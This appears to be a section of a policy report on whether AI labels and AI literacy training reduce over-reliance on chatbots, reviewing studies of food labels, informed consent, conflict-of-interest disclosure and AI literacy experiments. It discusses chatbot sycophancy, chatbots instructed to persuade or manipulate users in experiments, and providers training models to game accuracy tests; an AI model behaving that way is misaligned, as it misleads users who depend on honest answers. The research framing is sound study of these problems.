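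For an AI user, the effort of checking an answer depends on the question. She can look up a date in seconds, but to check a summary of a 60-page contract she may have to read the contract, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

### When the maker changes the product

Labels can also influence manufacturers, because a company may change its product to avoid printing an unflattering fact about it. From January 2006, US food companies had to state on their labels how much trans fat, an especially unhealthy fat, their products contained. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* reports that companies reformulated many foods to reduce or remove it. The change reached people who had never heard of trans fat, including children, and it didn't wear off when shoppers stopped reading the labels or forgot what they said.

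Label design seems to affect how companies respond. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* reviewed 26 articles on whether front-of-pack labels led companies to reformulate their products, most often by cutting salt, sugar or calories. Two studies of labels that only give figures found no effect. All but one of the articles on labels that interpret the figures, such as traffic lights, found some effect. In a direct comparison, sodium fell consistently over time in products with traffic-light labels, but not in those showing guideline daily amounts.

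Trans fat is an exception to that pattern, because the US label was only a number on the back of the pack. The label may have worked because the number had an obvious target, zero, and because companies could switch to other fats. Warning labels do not always lead companies to reformulate. New York City made chain restaurants put a warning icon beside very salty dishes, but *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* reports that the restaurants offered no fewer of these dishes about a year later. The paper suggests that the industry may need more time and further pressure.

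It is also hard to prove that a label caused a company to change its recipes. The company may have planned to cut salt anyway, or may have been responding to doctors and journalists. Even so, regulators now treat reformulation as a main purpose of food labels. *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration gives reformulation as one reason for its proposed front-of-pack nutrition box.

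### What an AI label would need

An AI label could have this effect only if better products received better labels, but the notice in Article 50(1) is the same for every chatbot.

| Label on a chatbot | Would it differ between products? | How a provider could earn a better one |
|---|---|---|
| "This is AI" | No | It could not |
| "AI can make mistakes" | No | It could not |
| Share of wrong answers on a standard test | Yes | Make the model more accurate |
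| How often it sides with users who are wrong | Yes | Make the model less sycophantic |

The provider must also be able to improve the product at a reasonable cost. This condition looks easy to meet, at least in part, because Naveed and Fain made a chatbot more accurate just by changing its instructions, which is cheaper than replacing the fat in a biscuit.

A company also has little reason to act on a label if customers ignore it and no journalist or large buyer compares the scores. An accuracy label for AI systems might be unusually useful, because users are poor judges of accuracy and a published score would give the provider of a more accurate chatbot something to advertise. Businesses and public bodies that buy AI systems in bulk would probably take more notice of such scores than private users would, just as food companies can respond to a label that most shoppers never read.

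Measurement is the hardest part of labeling a chatbot. A tin of soup contains the same amount of salt whoever buys it, and any competent laboratory can measure it. A chatbot may be excellent on tax law and poor on drug interactions, and how often it misleads users depends on what they ask and how they word it. Its provider may also replace the underlying model after a few months, and the label would then need new tests.

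Companies would have a reason to improve the score instead of the product. A developer could train its model on questions like those in the test and leave it just as unreliable on everything else. Food labels have a similar problem. *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration* argues that added sugar, saturated fat and sodium are a crude guide to how healthy a food is. Regulators could reduce the problem by keeping the questions secret, changing them often and publishing separate scores for subjects such as medicine and law. To test for sycophancy, they could use cases with an agreed answer, such as the forum posts in the study by Cheng and colleagues. A score on those cases would still be an uncertain guide to the advice someone gets about her own marriage.

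The label would probably also have to be compulsory. Australia and New Zealand have had a voluntary Health Star Rating for food since 2014 (Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues, 2020, *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation*). Under a voluntary scheme for chatbots, a provider with a poor score could leave the label off.

### What carries over to AI

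The findings on habituation should apply to AI notices almost unchanged, because they concern how people react to repeated messages and depend little on the subject. The gap between laboratory and field results is likely to apply too. Calorie labels can work in a laboratory and fail in a restaurant, so a one-hour experiment in which people read a new AI notice carefully will tend to overstate the notice's effect in its second month.

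The success of cigarette warnings is a poor guide to how well chatbot warnings would work. Every cigarette does harm, so a warning helps whenever it stops someone from smoking one. But most of a good chatbot's answers are right, so a frightening notice that leads a user to reject more of them at random can leave her with fewer correct results, like the generally cautious user in the first section's example.

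Fact-checkers' labels are therefore a better precedent for factual advice than cigarette warnings, but nobody can check every answer before the user sees it. A system that could reliably detect its own mistakes could correct them instead of labelling them. Partial signals are possible, such as the coloured words that Bo and colleagues used to mark where a model's confidence was low.

Companion chatbots are more like cigarettes and alcohol in one respect, because for some users the harm may come from the amount of use rather than from any particular answer. A warning that only reduced use could help those users, but it would also deter people who get comfort from a companion without being harmed. The most attached users may also respond like the smokers in San Diego, who thought more about quitting but kept smoking as much as everyone else.

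## What informed consent and consumer education have changed

Patients who join a medical trial get much more explanation than smokers get from the picture and few words on a cigarette pack. They receive a long form about the study and its risks, usually talk with a researcher, and have good reason to pay attention to both. If explanation reliably produced understanding, it should do so for these patients. Research on consent is therefore useful for judging AI literacy courses, which also rely on explanation.

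### What patients understand

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that questioned patients, or the parents of child patients, about clinical trials.

| Point | Share who understood it |
|---|---|
| Patients may leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
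| The purpose of the trial | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| The use of a placebo, or dummy treatment | 53.3% |
| Randomisation: chance decides who gets which treatment | 52.1% |

Randomisation may have come last because patients are used to doctors choosing their treatment. AI courses have a similar difficulty. People who answer a question fluently and in detail usually know something about it, so learners have to set aside the habit of trusting such answers, as well as learn that AI systems can sound just as fluent when they are wrong.

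Two-thirds of patients understood the risks in general, but only 54.9% could name one. Patients also did worse on several points when researchers asked open questions rather than multiple-choice ones, and fewer could name a risk the longer researchers waited to ask. A chatbot user has the harder task of recalling possible errors herself, because she has no list to choose from when a doubtful answer appears.

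Trial participants' understanding did not improve measurably in 30 years, despite many efforts to improve consent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that understanding may already be as high as it can get, that trials have become more complicated, or that researchers have not tried hard enough. They add that their analysis may have been too weak to detect an improvement.

Understanding varies widely around the averages. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies in which understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. In one study in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. In another study, every patient in one group knew the risks, but they could look up the answers in the consent form.

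Patients are also poor judges of their own understanding. In a study from Argentina in the same review, 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test. An employer who ends an AI course by asking staff whether they feel well informed may get equally misleading answers.

### Better forms and longer conversations

Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve consent and could combine the results for 22 of them. Effect sizes in this report are given as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Longer conversations improved understanding by a d of 0.53. Videos and computer presentations improved it by 0.30, but this result could have been due to chance.

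The average effect of 1.73 for rewritten forms is doubtful, because only 41% of the rewritten forms in the review produced a significant improvement, and several raised scores by just two or three percentage points. Results for conversations also varied. Cancer patients who got a phone call from an oncology nurse after the usual explanation scored 83%, compared with 66% for those who got no call. In a different trial, an extra talk with the enrolling doctor raised scores only from 60% to 63%, which could have been chance.

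A newer trial shows that shortening a consent form does not guarantee better understanding. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, asked 334 US adults to imagine joining a study of a stroke drug. Some read the real study's 21-page form, some a 14-page version in plainer language with tables, and some a three-page summary in equally plain language. Readers of the 14-page version answered 79.3% of the questions correctly, against 65.7% for the original. Readers of the summary scored 69.3%, which was not significantly better than the original. At least 93% of each group felt well informed.

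Another method, called teach-back, is to ask patients to explain the information in their own words and then correct any mistakes. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a systematic review in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, appeared to work best. Repeated testing can also help. In a trial that Nishimura and colleagues include, elderly volunteers who retook a quiz up to three times after making mistakes scored 89%, compared with 69% for the others. However, retaking the same quiz partly teaches people its answers.

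Few professionals check understanding properly. Only 17% of hospital doctors in one survey routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them, according to the same review of teach-back. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, mostly by asking whether they had any questions. In an earlier analysis of 82 recorded consent conversations, staff did not confirm understanding in nearly 83% of them. Asking for questions is a weak check because people who have misunderstood something may not know it, and others stay silent. In one of the studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska review, 10% of patients admitted they had been afraid to ask.

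### Terms that nobody opens

Most patients say they read the consent form, but hardly anyone reads the terms of an online service. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did looked at only a small part of it.

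People miss even outrageous terms. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment, and about 98% missed the clause.

Skipping the terms is often sensible, since a customer cannot negotiate them and would need many hours to read them all. A click on "I agree" is therefore no evidence that anyone has learned anything. Similarly, an employer could send all staff a policy on AI and have a complete record of their clicks without having taught anyone.

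### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosures are useless when people don't read them, and some leave people worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) examines advisers with a conflict of interest, who gain if the client makes a particular choice. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full.

The researchers asked 147 students to act as advisers or clients. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Clients saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Clients always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when clients guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when clients guessed too high, and clients in one of these groups saw a bold note under the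 advice disclosing this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing a conflict of interest led advisers to exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may raise their figures because they expect clients to discount them, or may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. When clients knew about the conflict, their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because high and low guesses cancelled out. Their individual guesses were further from the truth than those of clients who didn't know.

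Students in the experiment tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and clients who sensibly discounted the inflated advice could end up less accurate. A second experiment avoided this problem by having 261 people estimate the sale prices of local houses, with detailed information about each one. Clients kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand.

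The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,138 when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did. With disclosure, clients departed from the advice by $25,609 on average instead of $11,216, but this did not offset the extra exaggeration. Clients earned 87 cents per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Most advisers recommended the worse lottery when they would earn a reward only if the client picked it. This recommendation was followed by 52% of clients when the adviser did not disclose the reward and 81% when the adviser did. Clients felt uncomfortable about depriving the adviser of the reward. Disclosure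 also lowered their trust in the advice, so a questionnaire about trust would have recorded it as a success.

A disclosure can even work as a recommendation. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video in which an actor playing a surgeon offered surgery or radiation for prostate cancer. In one version the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery and added that surgeons know more about it. The men who heard this took the admission as a sign of expertise, so more of them chose surgery (74%, compared with 65% of the others).

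### When the backfire disappears

In later experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when clients could punish them, or when professional norms put the client first. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure typically reduced bias among real financial and medical advisers, whose norms often favour clients, but tended to increase it among ordinary participants playing financial advisers.

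Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. In some, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the right answer, so anyone who went outside it had plainly lied. Most biased doctors, by contrast, sincerely believe in the treatment they recommend, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. The objection applies to chatbots too, because a user who gets flattering advice about a quarrel will rarely find out what better advice would have been, and so has little basis for punishing the provider.

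The effect of disclosure also changes when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first found the same backfire in 97 pairs of participants estimating the number of filled dots in a grid. They then let advisers choose whether to accept a payment scheme that rewarded bad advice, and 63% accepted it when it would stay secret, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Clients got the right answer 35% of the time with disclosure and 14% without it, mainly because disclosure left fewer advisers with anything to gain from misleading them.

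Some food companies changed their recipes to avoid an unflattering label. A provider that had to disclose payments for recommending certain products could likewise refuse the payments, but a notice that its chatbot is AI gives it nothing to change. Deck and Tracy argue in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. This argument is weaker for chatbots, since Naveed and Fain found that users may trust the more accurate chatbot less.

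The pressure to comply is easier to reduce. When a third party told clients about the adviser's reward, 52% followed the bad recommendation, compared with 84% when advisers disclosed it themselves. Letting clients change their minds after the adviser had left lowered compliance from 88% to 50%. People probably worry less about offending software, but someone attached to a companion chatbot may feel some of the same discomfort. It may therefore be better to put a notice outside the conversation than to have the companion deliver it.

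Disclosure may do very little outside the laboratory. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment with 1,903 patients at a large US hospital. All had appointments with doctors who had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year, and some received a letter disclosing this. The letter improved patients' knowledge of these payments but did not significantly change their trust in the doctor or how many missed or cancelled the appointment. Those outcomes don't show whether patients weighed the doctor's advice differently during the appointment.

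Even if patients did discount the advice, they would not always benefit. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, studied advisers who gave good advice but still had to disclose a conflict. Sah warns that the resulting loss of trust may lead people to disregard valuable advice, which is under-reliance.

### Financial education

Financial education is the closest precedent for a literacy mandate. Governments and employers teach people general knowledge, such as how interest compounds, hoping it will help them make better decisions months or years later about products the teacher has never seen. Researchers have evaluated hundreds of these programmes, and two large reviews reached different conclusions.

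*Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) pooled 201 earlier studies and found that financial education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour, and less among people on low incomes. The effects also faded, and even programmes with many hours of teaching had a negligible effect on behaviour after 20 months. Studies that only compared people with more and less financial knowledge found a stronger link between knowledge and behaviour, but much of it disappeared once the researchers accounted for personality traits such as a willingness to plan ahead.

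*Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 76 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants. Financial education improved knowledge by about 0.2 standard deviations and behaviour by about 0.1. The trials do not show clearly whether the effects fade after six months.

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. A d of roughly 0.06 looks smaller when it is expressed as 0.1% of the variation explained. If half of an untrained group saves regularly, the 2014 estimate implies that between 52% and 53% of a trained group would do so, and the later estimate implies about 54%. The later estimate is clearly larger, but neither effect would change people's finances much.

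The evidence had also changed. Few randomised trials of financial education existed when Fernandes and colleagues did their review, so they included many weaker studies. Weak studies usually exaggerate effects, so leaving them out cannot by itself explain the higher average in the later review. The newer trials seem to have found larger effects. Kaiser and colleagues also used a method that allows the true effect to differ between programmes, which stops a few very large studies from dominating the average. Their review is the better guide to what a programme achieves in its first months, because randomised trials separate the effect of teaching from the traits of people who sign up. It gives much less reason to think the effects last two years.

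Both reviews broadly agree that teaching improves knowledge more than it changes behaviour, which may be their most important finding for AI courses. If an AI course changed behaviour as much as the average financial programme in the later review, an employer with 1,000 staff, half of whom already checked the sources in a chatbot's answers, would end up with about 40 more who did. If the course took each person an hour, that would be 25 hours of staff time for every person who changed. That might be worthwhile for a law firm, but it would not be for a company that uses chatbots to draft party invitations.

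### What a duty like Article 4 leaves out

Good timing is the best-supported way to improve financial education. Fernandes and colleagues recommend teaching people just before they make a decision, so that they have no time to forget. Kaiser and Menkhoff (2017) reviewed 126 evaluations in *Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior, and If So, When?* and also concluded that success depends on a "teachable moment", as well as on more intensive teaching. They found tentative signs that compulsory programmes work less well than voluntary ones, which is a reason for caution about any mandate.

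An employer could apply this by training staff when they first get access to a system, or just before they use it for a task where mistakes have serious consequences. Article 4 does not require this timing, so an organisation can train everyone in January and introduce a new chatbot in October.

There is less evidence that practice helps. In both of Cain's experiments, clients learned the true values during the later rounds and could see how far the advice had misled them, but they did no better afterwards. Cain cautions that there were too few rounds to draw a firm conclusion. A client who learned that a house had sold for $175,000 knew that the last suggestion was too high but still had to guess how far to discount the next one. Practice for AI users would probably need to show them why an answer was wrong and how they could have found out. Article 4 lets employers decide whether staff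 practise.

Research on consent gives good support for checking what people have understood, though most of those studies measured patients' knowledge and not what they then did. Checking what staff understood after a course would at least reveal when it had failed, which their own opinions of it would not. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur recommends evaluating training, but Article 4 does not require it.

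The law may even discourage employers from testing their staff. If half the staff fail, the employer has a written record that they did not understand the system, which a claimant could use as evidence after something goes wrong. Keeping only an attendance list avoids that risk. A legislator who wanted better training could require a short test of whether staff can spot wrong answers from the system they use, and protect employers who retrain staff who do poorly.

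## Whether AI literacy training reduces over-reliance

The best way to find out whether AI literacy training works is to test whether people can spot a system's wrong answers, but few researchers have done this. The experiments so far suggest that reading about AI's faults can make people more cautious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Practice with a chatbot looks more promising. However, no published trial seems to have measured whether the kind of workplace training that Article 4 prompts reduces over-reliance.

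### Reading about AI

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) is the most direct test. Puppart and Aru randomly gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school either a full or a short text. The full text explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The short text only introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 on the short one.

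The students then saw eight maths puzzles written for seventh and eighth graders, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's solution or picked from four other answers.

| | Short text | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

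The rise in under-reliance was large and statistically significant (d = 0.78). Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put students off ChatGPT, since a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall slightly, and the trial was too small to show whether that fall was more than chance. The published averages are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13.

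After rejecting a wrong answer, students chose the right one only 22 times out of 69 (32%), little better than the 25% expected from guessing blindly among the four options. To benefit from doubting a chatbot, a person needs some other way to reach the answer.

Students who read the full text reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about those. They also didn't take longer to make their decisions. More than half of all the students accepted a solution in which ChatGPT had calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, an error people can notice without knowing anything about AI.

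The experiment has other weaknesses. Only ten of the 72 invited schools took part. The researchers excluded five students who had read the full text in under 30 seconds, although a real course would have such students too. Half of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong, a much higher share than a current model would get wrong on such puzzles.

Two earlier experiments had better results, according to Puppart and Aru. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text significantly reduced over-reliance by warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a real chatbot differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. A simulated system's recommendation may also be easier to doubt than a chatbot's page of fluent reasoning.

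Chiang and Yin's text had the further advantage of telling people when the system was likely to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines a more ambitious version of this idea, in which software looks for patterns in the questions a language model gets wrong and users learn not to use the model for such questions. A 2023 attempt did not make people more accurate. The paper argues that the approach could still work, because the errors of the models it examined do follow patterns. But the lessons are unlikely to help unless the software identifies those patterns correctly.

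### Practising with a chatbot

Practice seems to have helped pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop that explained how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils then worked in small groups on prompts, the instructions people give a chatbot. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the reply and improved the prompt where necessary.

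Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not answered six science questions with a chatbot's help. Each question came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
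| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The difference for good prompts could have been due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. Pupils who took the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

The workshop may have taught pupils how to act on their doubts. Pupils who had not attended gave answers about four points worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own, while those who had attended did no worse. Follow-up questions were also associated with better answers only among pupils who had attended, which suggests that they asked better questions. The Estonian students had no such practice, and most of those who rejected a wrong answer replaced it with another wrong one.

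The study by Clerc and colleagues has important limits as evidence about over-reliance. It measured how pupils handled poor prompts and incomplete answers, but not how often they accepted a false statement. Neither the workshop nor the test covered checking facts against other sources or recognising sycophancy.

The timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the classes that did may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and they may have been less keen than those who took it. The figures for follow-up questions cover only pupils who had accepted a poor prompt. Fewer workshop pupils did so, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Still, the difference in follow-up questions is large (d = 0.80), and these problems probably don't explain all of it.

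Longer courses may achieve more. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports a teacher's observation that several groups of students tended to accept AI answers uncritically at the start of a course. By the end, they accepted answers mainly on subjects where they had confirmed that the system did well. These were informal impressions with no comparison group, from a teacher judging a course they had designed.

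### Resisting persuasion

Other experiments have tested whether teaching protects people from a chatbot that is trying to influence them. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, asked some participants to spend about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers and chose between replies to earn a higher reward. The exercises included examples of stereotypes and manipulation. The other participants watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

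All 274 participants, adults living in the United States, then talked with a chatbot that either asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels and promoted some of them as "featured". The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the role-play group than in the group that saw the video (p = .045). This is a smaller effect than 42% fewer people being persuaded. If half of the video group had been persuaded, it would mean that about 37% of the role-play group were.

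This result only just reached statistical significance, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands, and people may be more careful with their own money.

It is also unclear whether the role-play improved anyone's judgement, because persuasion fell in all three situations, including the appeal for a genuine charity. Among people who agreed to pay, there were some hints of better judgement, as those in the role-play group gave more to the charity ($72 on average, against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, against $61). But Fan and colleagues report no significance test for these amounts, which leave out everyone who refused.

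The questionnaire results do not explain why the role-play worked. Participants who did the role-play afterward rated their own AI literacy higher than those who watched the video, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a more precise result with a much shorter lesson. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, they showed people a four-sentence warning just before those people discussed politics with a chatbot. The warning was that people can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that the model may then present only one side of an issue. Orchinik and Rand call this a literacy intervention, although it could equally count as a disclaimer.

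They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, one on housing policy and the other on 15 political questions. In both, the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's mind. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, or by about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

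Every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was trying to persuade, so the warning was true for everyone who saw it. The experiments therefore can't show how the warning would affect someone talking to an honest chatbot. People's general trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning was at least partly targeted. But a person could still trust AI in general while ignoring good arguments from the chatbot she is using.

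### More caution or better discrimination

In the Estonian experiment, the gap between students' acceptance of right and wrong answers was smaller among those who read the full text, whereas better discrimination would have widened it. Students who read the short text accepted 81% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones, a gap of 25 percentage points. Those who read the full text accepted 63% and 49%, a gap of about 14 points.

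Changes of that size would be harmful with a better chatbot. If the user in the first section's example became more cautious by the same amount as the Estonian students, she would lose about seven correct results by rejecting right answers and gain less than one by rejecting wrong ones.

In the French study, the gap between good and poor prompts widened from about 12 points to 23, but this is weak evidence that pupils became better at telling them apart. Clerc and colleagues measured that ability separately from each pupil's general readiness to accept prompts. Workshop pupils scored higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are better evidence, because the workshop had a statistically significant effect on them.

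In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue that courses should explicitly aim to teach people when to trust an AI system and when not to. They think people need to understand how a system works before they can judge this. The Estonian result casts some doubt on this view, because students who felt they understood ChatGPT better were no better at judging its answers.

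However, Haritz and colleagues propose much more than a short text. They want pupils to sort objects by hand, draw the sorting rules as a diagram, write them as code, and eventually build a system of their own. Few schools seem to teach this way. Haritz and colleagues cite a review of 126 school activities on machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, and only two of those activities asked pupils to create something freely. They report no experiment of their own, so nobody yet knows whether such a course would reduce over-reliance.

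### How much teaching, and how soon the test

| Study | Teaching | Practice | Delay before the test | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Four sentences | No | None | Political views and a choice of charity |
| Puppart and Aru | About four minutes of reading | No | None | Right and wrong answers accepted |
| Fan and colleagues | About 15 minutes of role-play | Yes | Same session | Imaginary payments and hotel choices |
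| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | Yes | Two days | Prompts, follow-up questions and judgement of answers |

Four sentences had a clear effect on political persuasion, while four minutes of reading had no clear effect on over-reliance, so the amount of teaching does not explain the results. The difficulty of the task may matter more. A participant could resist a persuasive chatbot just by keeping the opinion she already held, but a student who wanted to avoid a wrong answer had to find the mistake in a page of reasoning and then solve the puzzle alone. The warning about persuasion also described exactly what was about to happen, whereas most of the many faults described in the Estonian text had nothing to do with the puzzle on the screen.

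Practice is the most obvious difference between the French and Estonian studies, but the difference in their results can't be attributed to practice alone. The French workshop was also about 30 times as long, had a teacher, and was followed by an easier test. A better comparison would give two groups the same facts for the same length of time and let only one group practise.

Even long training leaves people open to error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the patients.

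Doctors offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered suggestions with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six patients. The loss may have been twice as large on the three patients whose suggestions contained errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

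Every doctor in this trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that the course failed. Doctors without training might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also recruited only doctors with AI training, 60 of them. But the Pakistani result does show that 20 hours of teaching doesn't make a doctor safe from a chatbot's mistakes, and few employers will offer their staff that much.

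None of the experiments in the table tested people more than two days after the lesson, but staff may need to remember a course for months. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites misinformation research in which the protection from a lesson weakened after about 13 days without a reminder. If AI lessons fade as quickly, someone who takes an annual course would have its full benefit for about two weeks of the year.

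### People who think they know AI well

Training could also do harm by making people overconfident. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test, some of them with ChatGPT. They could earn extra money by estimating their scores accurately. The first experiment had 246 participants and the second had 452, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment. In the first, people with AI scored about three points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about four points.

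Participants who rated themselves more AI literate overestimated their performance more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". "Brings" is too strong, because nobody in these experiments received training. The researchers compared people who already rated their AI literacy differently, and those people may also differ in other ways. Someone who overrates herself at everything would report both high AI literacy and a high score, whether or not she had taken a course.

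Other correlations point in the opposite direction. Puppart and Aru cite a study of clinicians in which those who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. In another study they cite, people who knew more about AI tended to show less over-reliance and less under-reliance. Like the Aalto finding, these are correlations, so they can't establish that knowledge of AI caused the difference. Clinicians who know machine learning well may also be more confident about treatment.

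To test whether a course causes overconfidence, researchers would have to assign people to it at random and then ask how well they thought they had done. Puppart and Aru came close to this by having students rate how sure they were of their answer after each puzzle. Students who had read the full text averaged 3.58 out of 5 and the others averaged 3.67, so there was no sign that the lesson made students overconfident. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, and a four-minute text may not make anyone feel like an expert.

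Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too much or too little, depending on whether they overrate what they achieve with its help or their own ability. People who think they and ChatGPT have done well together may stop checking, and Aalto University reports that most participants in a study asked ChatGPT only once per question. But Koch describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

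A correlation is enough to show that self-ratings are a bad way to choose who needs training. An employer who excused staff because they called themselves experienced AI users could be excusing the people with the least accurate view of their own work. The French study supports this, since pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with their scores on the science questions.

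### Training at work

The closest thing to a trial of workplace training took place at Gap Inc., the American clothing retailer. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports on 388 employees at a one-day training event. Everyone could use Copilot, an AI assistant made by the researchers' employer, Microsoft. Half of the employees learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. The others learned to treat it as a "thought partner", with guided practice in improving its answers over several exchanges. Each employee then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company, and a language model graded the responses.

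The best documents from the thought-partner group were better than the best from the other group. But the thought-partner group trained in the afternoon and the other group in the morning, so the time of day could explain the difference. The analysis covers only 210 documents, and document length affected the grading model's scores.

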